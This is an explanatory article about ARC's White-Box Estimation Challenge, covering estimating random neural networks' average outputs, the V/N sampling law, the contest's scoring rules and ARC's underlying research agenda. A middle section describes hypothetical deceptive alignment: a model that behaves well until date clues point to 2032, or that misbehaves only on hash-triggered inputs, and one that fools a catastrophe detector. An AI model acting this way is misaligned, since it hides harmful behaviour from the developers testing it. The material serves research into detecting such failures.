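# The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

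## What the contest asks, and the ideas needed to follow it

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, also called WhestBench, is a research competition that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd announced in late spring 2026. Contestants write an algorithm that receives all the weights of a randomly generated neural network and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. Running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean of the outputs also gives an estimate. The goal is to come closer to the true average than this method does with the same amount of computation.

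The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that does mainly theoretical research on aligning future machine-learning systems with human interests. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the motive for the contest is that a highly intelligent AI system may not reveal how it would act in unusual situations, however many inputs it is tested on. AIcrowd lists five organisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and Wilson Wu of ARC, and Sharada Mohanty and Dipam Chakraborty of AIcrowd. They took the problem from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which all three ARC organisers co-wrote.

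The timetable slipped more than once. A warm-up round opened on 28 May, according to AIcrowd's contest page. Phase 1, the first round with prize money, opened on 18 June, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd first planned to end it on 31 July, but its *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026) moved the close to 10 August and the start of Phase 2 to 18 August. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives 17 October as the close of Phase 2 submissions, four weeks later than originally planned, and 24 October as the deadline for written descriptions of the methods. In the discussion under that notice, a contestant gave 15 November as the day for naming the winners.

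AIcrowd's first timetable also listed a workshop, marked "to be determined", on 11 and 12 December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The contest was not among the 16 accepted competitions that NeurIPS (2026) published in late July, so the workshop is best treated as an early plan.

### The networks

The contest uses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are about the simplest neural networks there are. An MLP takes in a list of numbers and transforms it layer by layer. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron does two things. It forms a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before, using its own set of weights. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Here that function is ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by zero:

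ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

If every layer has n neurons, the weights of one layer fill a square table, or matrix, of n by n numbers. Write x for the input, W₁ for the first layer's matrix, W₂ for the second's, and so on up to layer L. The whole network is then

h₀ = x, and h_k = ReLU(W_k h_(k−1)) for k = 1, 2, …, L

where h_k is the list of n numbers that leaves layer k. The number n is the network's width and L is its depth. There is nothing else in the network: once the weights are known, so is everything it will ever do.

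The organisers changed the network's width and depth from round to round. The table gives the sizes, the number of weights, and the approximate number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed to run the network once. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a run takes about twice as many FLOPs as there are weights.

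| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Weights | FLOPs for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.5 million | 1.05 million |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 16.8 million | 33.6 million |

The networks in the paper by Wu and colleagues end with one more matrix multiplication, without a ReLU after it. The contest leaves this out, and ARC remarks that the omission makes essentially no difference. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Anyone who knows the average of every neuron in the last hidden layer can compute the average output exactly with one final multiplication.

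Each of the n input numbers is drawn at random, independently of the others, from the standard normal (or Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected output is the average output over all possible inputs, weighted by their probability. It is a list of n numbers, one for each neuron in the last layer.

The weights are also random, but a computer draws them once and they stay fixed while the input varies. Wu and colleagues stress this point because much of the theory of random networks averages over the weights as well, and so describes a typical network. That doesn't help here, because two neurons in the same layer have different weights and therefore different averages, and an entry has to estimate each average accurately for the particular network it is given.

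### Why the weights have variance 2/n

Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This choice is called He initialisation, and Wu and colleagues take it from a 2015 paper by He and co-authors. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* explains that it stops the numbers in a deep network from exploding or vanishing.

Suppose the numbers entering a layer have a mean square of 1, as the network's inputs do. A neuron adds up n of them, each multiplied by an independent weight of variance 2/n, so the mean square of the sum is n × (2/n) × 1 = 2. Each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum is too. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which on average halves the mean square. The layer's outputs therefore have a mean square of 1 again, and the same calculation applies to the next layer.

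The 2 in 2/n exactly makes up for the half of the mean square that ReLU removes. With variance 1/n, the mean square would halve at every layer and shrink by a factor of about four billion over the 32 layers of Phase 1. With variance 4/n, it would grow by the same factor. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) gives the same reason for choosing 2/n, but in terms of the output, whose variance stays around 1.

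### Sampling and the V/N law

The contest measures accuracy by mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the reference value, averaged over the neurons in the last layer. If the last layer had only two neurons and the estimates were off by 0.01 and 0.03, the mean squared error would be (0.0001 + 0.0009)/2 = 0.0005. Squaring makes large misses count for more than small ones. It also shrinks errors below 1, so a mean squared error of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.01.

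The standard way to estimate the expected output is sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method. Draw N random inputs, run the network on each, and average the N outputs. How far off will the answer be? Let V be the variance of one neuron's output, which is the average squared distance between its output on a single random input and its true average. The errors of independent samples partly cancel, so the variance of the sum of N outputs is N × V, and not N² × V as it would be if they all missed in the same direction. Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N². What remains is

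expected squared error = V/N

The typical error is the square root of this, √(V/N), called the standard error. (AIcrowd's tutorial page *Stage 1* gives the square-root rate for the mean squared error, but that rate applies to the error before squaring.) Because of the square root, halving the typical error takes four times as many runs, and one more correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many.

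AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated* reports a measured variance of about 0.18, on average, for a final-layer neuron. Under this law, sampling with 10,000 runs of a warm-up network should therefore reach a mean squared error of 0.18/10,000, or 0.000018, and take about 10.5 billion operations. An entry that answers zero for every neuron has a mean squared error of about 0.74 on AIcrowd's example network. The law also applies to the organisers' reference values, which are themselves sampled. AIcrowd runs each evaluation network on a billion random inputs, which leaves a squared error of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, far too small to affect a comparison between the methods AIcrowd discusses.

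Sampling is hard to beat partly because its error, V/N, does not depend directly on the network's depth or on how complicated its computation is. A deeper network takes more compute to run, but the average of N runs is just as reliable if V is the same. Sampling also has no systematic error, so it converges on the right answer given enough runs. A method that calculates the average from the weights has no such guarantee. To beat sampling, it must be more accurate within the same compute budget.

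### One neuron by hand

A single neuron is the simplest case that shows where an advantage could come from. If its weighted sum z follows the standard normal distribution and its output is ReLU(z), what is its average output?

A black-box estimate uses only outputs. For example, we can draw 10,000 values of z, replace the negative ones with zero, and take the mean. The variance of ReLU(z) is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so by the V/N law the standard error is √(0.341/10,000), about 0.006. One batch might give 0.393 and the next 0.404. Reducing the standard error to 0.00005, half a unit in the fourth decimal place, would take around 136 million samples.

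A white-box estimate uses what is known about the inside of the neuron. Negative values of z contribute nothing to the average. Positive values contribute z times the height of the bell curve at z, which is e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). The average is the area under that product from zero to infinity. Since z e^(−z²/2) is the derivative of −e^(−z²/2), the area comes out exactly:

average of ReLU(z) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

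These formulas use no samples and have no random error. AIcrowd credits their classical derivation, for the mean of a Gaussian with its negative part cut off, to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, so its weighted sum is z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Because the inputs are independent standard normal variables, z is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The average output is therefore 0.399, as before. Doubling both weights doubles the standard deviation of z to 2, which doubles the average output to 0.798. In general, a first-layer neuron's average output is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, divided by √(2π).

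This calculation gives the exact average for every neuron in the first layer of any network in the contest. For a layer of 256 neurons, it involves squaring and adding 65,536 weights, which takes about as much arithmetic as running that layer on one input. The contest is difficult because the same method does not work at every layer.

### Why a deep network has no such formula

The trick fails at the second layer. It requires the weighted sum to be exactly normal, which was true at the first layer because the inputs were normal. The second layer's inputs are ReLU outputs, which aren't normal because they are exactly zero half the time and otherwise follow one side of a bell curve.

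A small example illustrates the damage. Two first-layer neurons output ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normals. A second-layer neuron subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU to the difference. The signs of x₁ and x₂ give four cases.

- If both are negative, both first-layer neurons are off and the output is zero.
- If only x₂ is positive, the difference is negative and the output is again zero.
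- If only x₁ is positive, which happens a quarter of the time, the output is x₁. This case adds 0.199 to the average.
- If both are positive, the output is x₁ − x₂ whenever that is above zero. This takes a two-dimensional integral, and adds 0.083.

The exact average is 0.282. A quicker method skips the cases and treats the difference as normal. The variance of the difference is twice 0.341, or 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826, and the formula from the first layer gives an average of 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329. That is 17 per cent too high, and more computing won't reduce the error, because it comes from assuming that the difference is normally distributed.

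Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, few enough to work through one by one, but a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. A random 256-by-256 weight matrix is almost certain to be invertible, in which case every combination occurs for some inputs. Within one combination the layer is just a linear function, which is easy to handle. But the exact average after a second layer involves adding up all of the combinations, each with its own integral over a region of 256-dimensional space, and later layers divide those regions further. AIcrowd notes that the expected value has "no closed form", and Wu and colleagues call exact computation "typically intractable".

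The neurons are also no longer independent. All the neurons in a layer receive the same numbers, so an input that raises one neuron's value tends to raise or lower others too. These correlations change the variance of the next layer's sums, so ignoring them adds further error. AIcrowd says their build-up over the layers is the main reason depth makes the problem hard.

### Room for approximation

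A good approximation may still be possible. A second-layer neuron in the contest adds up 256 or 1,024 terms, rather than the two in the example, and the sum of many small, nearly independent terms has a distribution close to a bell curve even when the individual terms do not. The normal shortcut is therefore much less wrong in a wide network. Wu and colleagues compare the situation to a definite integral that has no neat answer but has a rapidly converging series. The first few terms of the series may be more accurate than any practical number of random samples.

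Even crude approximations can do well. The simplest method in the contest's starter kit, mean propagation, carries forward an average for each neuron and treats the neurons as independent. It takes about as much computation as one run of the network, and on AIcrowd's example network its mean squared error is about 0.0005. By the V/N law, with V at 0.18, sampling needs about 360 runs to match that. The measured errors therefore support a saving of a few hundred times. AIcrowd's figure of about 10,000 times compares mean propagation with a considerably more accurate sampling run. More computing time does not reduce mean propagation's error, but sampling keeps improving with more runs, and at 10,000 runs, well within what the contest allows, it is far more accurate.

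To compete at such budgets, a white-box method needs a better description of each layer, one that stays accurate as layers accumulate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already found one for shallow networks. It reported in May 2026 that, at width 256 with four hidden layers, its best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation and in some cases matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. The same methods break down as depth grows, and the contest began at eight layers, twice the depth of that result.

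The rules do not require contestants to work from the weights. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* (2026) invites sampling, calculation and mixtures of the two, all of which compete on the same leaderboard. In the announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be "mechanistic", meaning that they work out an estimate from a network's structure without running it on random inputs.

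The idea behind this is a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. As Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) state it in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, every computational process that starts from a random input has a mechanistic estimator for its average output that performs at least as well as sampling. They once conjectured something stronger. Sampling has an expected squared error of V with one run, V/2 with two, V/3 with three and so on, and the sum of these errors grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always keep this sum finite, which would mean always beating sampling by at least a small margin. In December 2026 they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and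 they consider it only a small piece of evidence against it.

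## Why ARC wants to predict behaviour from weights

ARC measures itself against sampling because sampling can miss the failures ARC cares about most. Hilton (2025) gives a toy example in *Low probability estimation*. An AI model searches everything it receives for clues to the current year. It behaves exactly as its developers want until the clues point to 2032, then does something completely different. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing, but only until it detects an opportunity to do otherwise.

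If testers show the model newspaper articles with the dates changed, a capable model may notice that the rest of the article doesn't fit the date and conclude that this is a test. The trigger can also be mathematically hard to find. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. If a model misbehaves only on inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros, testers may never find such an input. In both examples, the weights still contain the branch that leads to the bad behaviour, and a method that reads the weights might find that branch without the trigger.

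### Putting a number on a rare failure

ARC calls the formal version of this problem low-probability estimation. The definition in *Low probability estimation in language models* starts from a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a test C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The task is to estimate

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D

even when p is too small for sampling to detect. Because C returns only 0 or 1, p is also the average value of C(M(x)). It is an expected output, like the one in the contest, of a network with a catastrophe test attached to its end.

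Suppose p is one in a trillion and the budget allows a billion runs. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that no run produces a catastrophe, in which case the estimate is zero. By the V/N law, with V very close to p, the typical error is √(p/N), or 1/√(pN) as a fraction of p. Estimating p to within ten per cent therefore takes about 100/p runs, or a hundred trillion. Hilton says such small probabilities matter because they can rise a great deal when conditions change. In the toy example, the probability of a catastrophe goes from almost nothing to near certainty on 1 January 2032.

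With a good estimator, testers would also no longer need to find an input that triggers the failure, only a distribution in which such inputs occur. If they can't guess who will be president in 2032, they can randomise the name, along with other details, and hope that some of the possible articles would convince the model. Hilton imagines an algorithm that finds three neurons, each detecting one detail. It works out from the weights that the failure occurs when all three fire together, without needing an article that makes them do so.

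In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) tested low-probability estimation on small language models with one to four layers and about a million parameters. (Gabriel Wu wrote this paper with Hilton; Wilson Wu works on the contest.) In place of a catastrophe, they used the event that a model ranked a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this event had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and let each method use about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model. Their best white-box method ran the model on n inputs, split the internal values from each run into two parts, and paired every first part with every second part to get n² artificial examples.

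The white-box method beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, a black-box approach that draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare event is more common and then corrects for the change. This result counts against ARC's approach, but only to a limited extent, because the white-box method still depended on sampled runs and used only the last hidden layer. ARC then turned to simpler networks. In May 2026, it reported that its algorithm, using about as much compute as N runs of a wide random MLP, sometimes estimated a probability a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. Sampling with N runs would return zero 99 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time it would nearly always overestimate the probability a hundredfold.

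### Training against a catastrophe detector

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) explain in *Competing with sampling* how such estimates could help to align a model M. Developers first build a catastrophe detector C, for example a group of language models that carefully investigate each of M's outputs. They then run two optimisations at once. One adjusts the input distribution D to maximise the average of C(M(x)), which pushes D towards inputs on which M fails. The other adjusts M to minimise that average. This scheme needs only the probability of a bad input, so developers don't have to find a specific one to train on, as they do in ordinary adversarial training.

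Neyman and colleagues call this a fine starting point but not a complete plan. If M is smarter than C, it may produce catastrophic outputs that C classifies as harmless. ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which means explaining why C normally returns 0 and flagging any input on which it returns 0 for an unusual reason. Even with a perfect detector, nobody knows how to compute the average of C(M(x)) efficiently when catastrophes are rare. The contest concerns this second problem, not anomaly detection.

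ARC illustrates the possible gain with a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds with probability one in a million, and an analysis of M, C and D shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million runs.

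This saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden cause made them all true together, the real probability would be one in a million, and the product would be too small by a factor of a trillion. Such a cause is likely in a deceptive model. An estimator that multiplied the probabilities without finding this cause would make a dangerous model look safe, so ARC needs the estimator to account for all the structure that matters.

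Most research on the insides of neural networks tries to give people a partial understanding of them. Neyman and colleagues instead want a full explanation that an algorithm can use, even if it is as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

### The matching sampling principle in full

The full statement of the matching sampling principle, in *Competing with sampling*, gives the mechanistic estimator an explanation of the network to work from. Write θ for a network's parameters and π for the explanation, which ARC also calls advice. The network M_θ takes two inputs: a context c, which acts as the question, and a random input x to average over. The number ε sets the accuracy, with ε² playing the part of 1/N. The principle is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all parameters θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer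 than θ, with which G meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

- **Time:** G takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- **Error:** E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

With N = 1/ε², the right-hand side of the error condition is V/N, the expected squared error of an N-sample estimate, averaged over contexts. The condition uses many contexts because, if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply contain the answer. An explanation roughly the size of the network can't hold the answers for every possible context, so it has to describe something that helps with all of them.

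The contest is a special case with no explanation. The random weights take the place of the context c, and θ and π are both empty. A random network has no learned structure to explain, so the estimator must use only the weights.

Without the last condition, the principle would be trivially true, because G could draw 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally it means that the estimator must deduce the average from the structure of the network. Suppose a rough analysis gives an average of 0, and a hundred runs on different inputs all return 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. For a mechanistic estimator, the runs only establish the outputs for a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so it must answer 100/2ⁿ until it finds a reason why the rest should behave in the same way.

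*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) applies this rule to every part of a network. If two neurons are correlated in a hundred runs, the estimator is not allowed to treat them as correlated in general. This relates fairly directly to deception, because a deceptive model's behaviour in the cases people have checked is a bad guide to its behaviour in other cases.

### From matching sampling to predicting rare failures

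Matching the squared error of sampling would not by itself be enough for rare catastrophes, because a useless estimator that always returns zero can do better. If the probability p of a catastrophe is one in a trillion, that estimator has a squared error of p², or 10⁻²⁴. Sampling N times has an expected squared error of about p/N, which for a billion samples is 10⁻²¹, a thousand times larger. Always returning zero gives the lower error whenever p is below 1/N. Wu and Hilton scored their language-model experiments with an error measure better suited to very small probabilities.

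Neyman and colleagues expect that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, and that trained networks have a lot of structure. ARC is counting on this further advantage. The three independent conditions show how it could arise, but the principle doesn't imply that it will.

*Competing with sampling* uses an example to show why an estimator that isn't allowed to generalise from samples might keep up with one that does. A circuit maps 100 bits to 0 or 1. A simple analysis predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, and the difference is too large to be chance. Around 10,000 samples would reveal it. If the cause is that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can correct for the resulting correlations without running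 the circuit.

Or perhaps only ten of the 100 bits affect the output. The circuit is then in effect a table of 1,024 random entries that happens to contain slightly more zeros than ones. An explanation that identifies those ten bits lets the estimator look up all 1,024 entries and compute the exact average. If it has time to look up only 512, it can assume an average of 0.5 for the rest, and its expected squared error is a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. Knowing the structure therefore still helps when the rest is pure chance, but not much, which is why ARC's general claim is only about matching random sampling.

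ARC has proved or tested the principle in particular cases, which is part of the evidence for it. One case is estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the right side of each of k random planes through the origin. ARC's algorithm adds the planes one at a time, keeps a simple polynomial approximation to the answer so far, and takes the polynomial's exact average at the end. A generalisation of this algorithm estimates the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s (the determinant without its alternating signs). According to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC has been able to do this mainly when the problem has a lot of symmetry. The most advanced case is cumulant propagation, ARC's method for wide random MLPs, but ARC still lists random MLPs whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem.

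All these objects are random. The evidence from trained networks is much thinner, and most of it comes from very small ones.

### The attempt to always beat sampling

For about six months ARC also worked on the stronger conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite cumulative squared error. ARC defines cumulative squared error as the sum of an estimator's expected squared errors with a budget of one run, two runs, three runs and so on.

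The table of 1,024 random entries shows how the errors can have a finite sum. After N lookups, the mechanistic estimator's expected squared error is V(1,024 − N)/1,024², which reaches zero after 1,024 lookups. These errors add up to about V/2, and the total is nearly the same for a table of any other large size. Sampling's errors add up to about 7.5V over the first 1,024 runs, and their sum keeps growing.

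Hilton and colleagues describe the advantage needed for a finite sum as a logarithmic speedup. Errors that shrink like V/(N(log N)²), for instance, have a finite sum. This is a modest demand, since the natural logarithm of a million is only 14 and that of a billion 21. Their note of 4 December 2026 reports mechanistic estimators that meet it in several cases:

- The fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula, a list of conditions that each require at least one of k statements to hold.
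- The single number that results from multiplying and summing random tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions.
- The covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations. Here the estimator succeeds for the worst possible chain, and not just for random ones.

The OpenAI model's counterexample is a long chain of random lookup tables. The process starts in one of B states, where B is a large number, and each of B tables in turn sends it to another state. The output depends on which half of the states it ends in. Inputs in the same group use the same tables, and the groups merge along the chain, so inputs that begin with different tables share the later ones.

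Two paths that reach the same state under the same tables are identical from then on. An algorithm can therefore store stretches of path in advance, follow a new path until it meets a stored one, and jump ahead. This takes on the order of B^(4/5) batches of lookups instead of B steps, and a further encoding trick keeps the computation per batch small. If B is about a million (2²⁰), then B^(4/5) is 65,536. Sampling can then do more runs with the same amount of computation, which raises the standard that a mechanistic estimator has to beat.

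The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts lookups in random tables. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the main version, about ordinary computing time, is very likely false too, although fully disproving it may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute. They also think the construction reveals a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the conjecture's wording.

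The original principle is unaffected, because it claims only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling. But ARC has lost a possible way to make it precise. If mechanistic estimators always beat sampling, researchers could have replaced the undefined word "mechanistic" with a purely formal test of whether an estimator beats sampling, and had AI systems search for estimators that pass. Another weakness of the test is that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample inputs more evenly than chance would, often pass it even though they aren't mechanistic. ARC still finds the test helpful in some cases, but it has stopped prioritizing this line of work, which took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call that effort a strategic mistake, mostly because ARC could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

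### The plan for trained networks

Something has to find the explanation for a trained network, so *Competing with sampling* adds a "train and explain" version of the principle. In this version, every training algorithm T should have an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. E receives the same random choices as T, including the initial weights and the order of the training data, and builds the explanation while T builds the network. The estimator must match sampling on average over those random choices as well as over contexts. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the cost of development would double, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

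The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction, which establishes a statement for a first case and then shows that it carries over from each case to the next. The first case, which the contest is about, is an untrained network with random weights. The inductive step would take an explanation that works for the current network and update it after each small change that training makes to the weights. The comparison is imperfect because an approximate explanation could become a little worse at each of the many steps needed to train a large model, whereas an inductive proof stays exact over any number of steps.

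ARC doesn't yet have the inductive step. Its method for random networks starts by treating the values in each layer as Gaussian, then tracks the simplest departures from that. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important, and the explanation might list which of these to track. Or it might describe a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights, so that the network again looks like a typical random draw. ARC already doubts that the second idea works as stated.

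In the plan Winer describes, ARC would eventually monitor training for new structure, turn that structure into advice for the estimator, use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce it. Training on a calculated probability could make a dangerous event less likely even if it never appears in the training samples, which ordinary training can't do. ARC has tried a small version of this, training one network to imitate another using calculated estimates of the difference between them. It worked, but no better than ordinary training.

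A weak point of the plan is that it also needs a description of real-world inputs. Matolcsi, who had left ARC, points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that some facts have no deeper explanation inside a network. For example, a model simply has to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But an explanation that may take such regularities as given might also take as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, and could therefore miss deception. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and to take as given only simple facts about outside data. How to separate the two in practice remains unsolved. The contest avoids this problem because its inputs come from a known Gaussian distribution.

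In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks it more likely than not that finding these explanations is much harder than finding the phenomena. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

### The dispute over random networks

When ARC announced the contest, a contestant commented that trained MLPs would be more motivating, since different techniques should work on them, and suggested a second leaderboard. ARC's researchers agreed that trained models are the real goal, but argued that a trained network still contains all the mess of a random one, with richer structure added. Researchers who study a behaviour in a trained network often explain part of it and then reach a messy part, and they can't tell whether that part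 is unimportant or essential to the behaviour. ARC wants to handle a purely random network first and then keep up as training adds structure. If that is impossible, it would rather find out soon and give up.

Another commenter questioned whether the mess is of the same kind. They expected the errors in an analysis of a trained network to have exploitable structure and not to look Gaussian. If so, a Gaussian with a few corrections might be the wrong starting point.

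The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, gives some evidence on both sides. One network has 10 parameters and picks out the smaller of two numbers. ARC used a handful of operations to calculate from its weights that it fails about once in 13,000 tries, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC roughly matched sampling. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons approximately compute. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and ARC could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough".

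This fits ARC's description of research that explains one part and then gets stuck on the messy rest. It doesn't show that better methods for random networks would help. Those methods work best in wide layers, and this network has only 16 hidden neurons. ARC's own work on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights also supports the critics. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, because in the worst case the terms it drops may be the largest.

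The objection is therefore right that ARC's present methods won't carry over unchanged. ARC's remaining argument is mainly for studying random networks first. Every trained network starts out random, so a plan to update an explanation throughout training needs an explanation that works at the start.

ARC also replied that once the organisers fix a way of producing trained networks, contestants can produce thousands of their own, measure the average outputs by brute force, and fit a model that predicts the average from the weights. Such a model could beat any mechanistic method without explaining anything. Another contestant agreed, and had already built a model that extracted memorised strings from a small network's weights faster than sampling. The contestant thought this kind of shortcut would fail if the contest required high numerical precision, so a well-chosen task might avoid the problem.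 Using random networks doesn't rule out fitting either, since the best entries in the warm-up round appear to have fed the results of cumulant propagation into small learned networks.

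## The task, the budget and the score

The matching sampling principle compares estimators that use the same amount of computation, so a contest based on it needs a measure of computation that contestants can't get around. The organisers revised their measure several times during the contest.

### What an entry predicts

An entry is a Python program that AIcrowd runs on a set of test networks. For each network, the program receives the weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and the budget, and returns a table of predicted averages with L rows and n columns. As before, h_k is the list of numbers that leaves layer k. The prediction in row k and column i, written Ŷ_(k,i), is an estimate of

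Y_(k,i) = E[h_(k,i)(x)], for x drawn from N(0, I)

which is the average output of neuron i in layer k. In Phase 2 the table has 16 rows of 1,024 averages.

Only the last row affects the score. The raw error on one network is

raw error = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Ŷ_(L,i) − Y_(L,i))²

where the sum runs over the n neurons of the last layer. AIcrowd reports the errors in the other rows to show contestants where a method starts to go wrong, and otherwise uses them only to help break ties. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), scoring every row would combine many separate problems, one for each depth.

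The reference values for Y come from a billion runs of the network. For Phase 1, AIcrowd estimated that this takes about 15,000 times the computation an entry may use. The Phase 1 variance is about 0.04, so the squared error of the reference values is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

### The three rounds

| Round | Width | Depth | FLOP budget per network | Runs the budget buys | Time limit per network | Submissions per team per day |
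|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 64,850 | 60 s | 50 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 64,850 | 60 s | 50 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 × 10¹²) | 65,536 | 120 s | 10 |

A Phase 2 network has 2⁴ layers of 2²⁰ weights each. At two operations per weight, one run takes 2²⁵ operations, plus about 0.05 per cent for the ReLUs. A contestant who simply samples can therefore do about 2⁴¹/2²⁵ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs within the budget of 2⁴¹ operations. The budgets of the two earlier rounds allow almost the same number.

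Methods that multiply whole matrices together, however, can do fewer such products per layer in Phase 2 than before. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, which is 2³¹ at width 1,024. *Everything we tried*, by the solo contestant 504aldo, therefore counts the Phase 2 budget as 1,024 matrix products, or 64 per layer, compared with about 250 per layer in the earlier rounds. Even so, AIcrowd chose the wider and shallower shape to make cumulant propagation more competitive, because variations on sampling had done best in Phase 1.

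The time limit is only a safeguard against programs that stall. For the warm-up, the table shows the default limit in AIcrowd's testing software. AIcrowd's *Participant Guide* gives the same limit for Phase 1. AIcrowd did not enforce it exactly. In the discussion under AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026), a contestant reported that an entry ran for 64.8 seconds on one network and still received a normal score. The contestant had already dropped several approaches because the published code suggested a 30-second cut-off.

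### The formula and its lower limit

The score on one network is

score = raw error × max(0.1, C/B)

where B is the budget and C is the computation that the entry used. AIcrowd averages this over the test networks, and lower is better. In Phase 1 it graded each entry on 50 public and 50 private networks, and left the prizes to a later rerun on new ones.

In an example from AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, an entry with a raw error of 0.000967 scores 0.00029 if it uses 30 per cent of its budget, and 0.0000967 if it uses 10 per cent or less.

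Without a lower limit, a program that did no arithmetic and predicted zero for every neuron would have C = 0, and so a perfect score of zero.

AIcrowd's main contest page gives the lower limit as 0.5 instead of 0.1, and its example budget is 3.4 × 10¹⁰, half the warm-up's real budget. Both numbers are probably left over from a draft. An early version of AIcrowd's *flop counting model* counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. By that count, 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations are enough for the same 64,850 runs.

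The evidence from all three rounds supports the 0.1 limit. *Scoring Model* already gave this limit on 10 June, during the warm-up. In the Phase 1 update, AIcrowd listed it among the rules that had not changed. In Phase 2, 504aldo submitted one of the organisers' example programs, which had a raw error of 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ and used 2.35 per cent of the budget. Its score was 3.93 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the raw error. There is no sign that AIcrowd ever graded an entry with the 0.5 limit.

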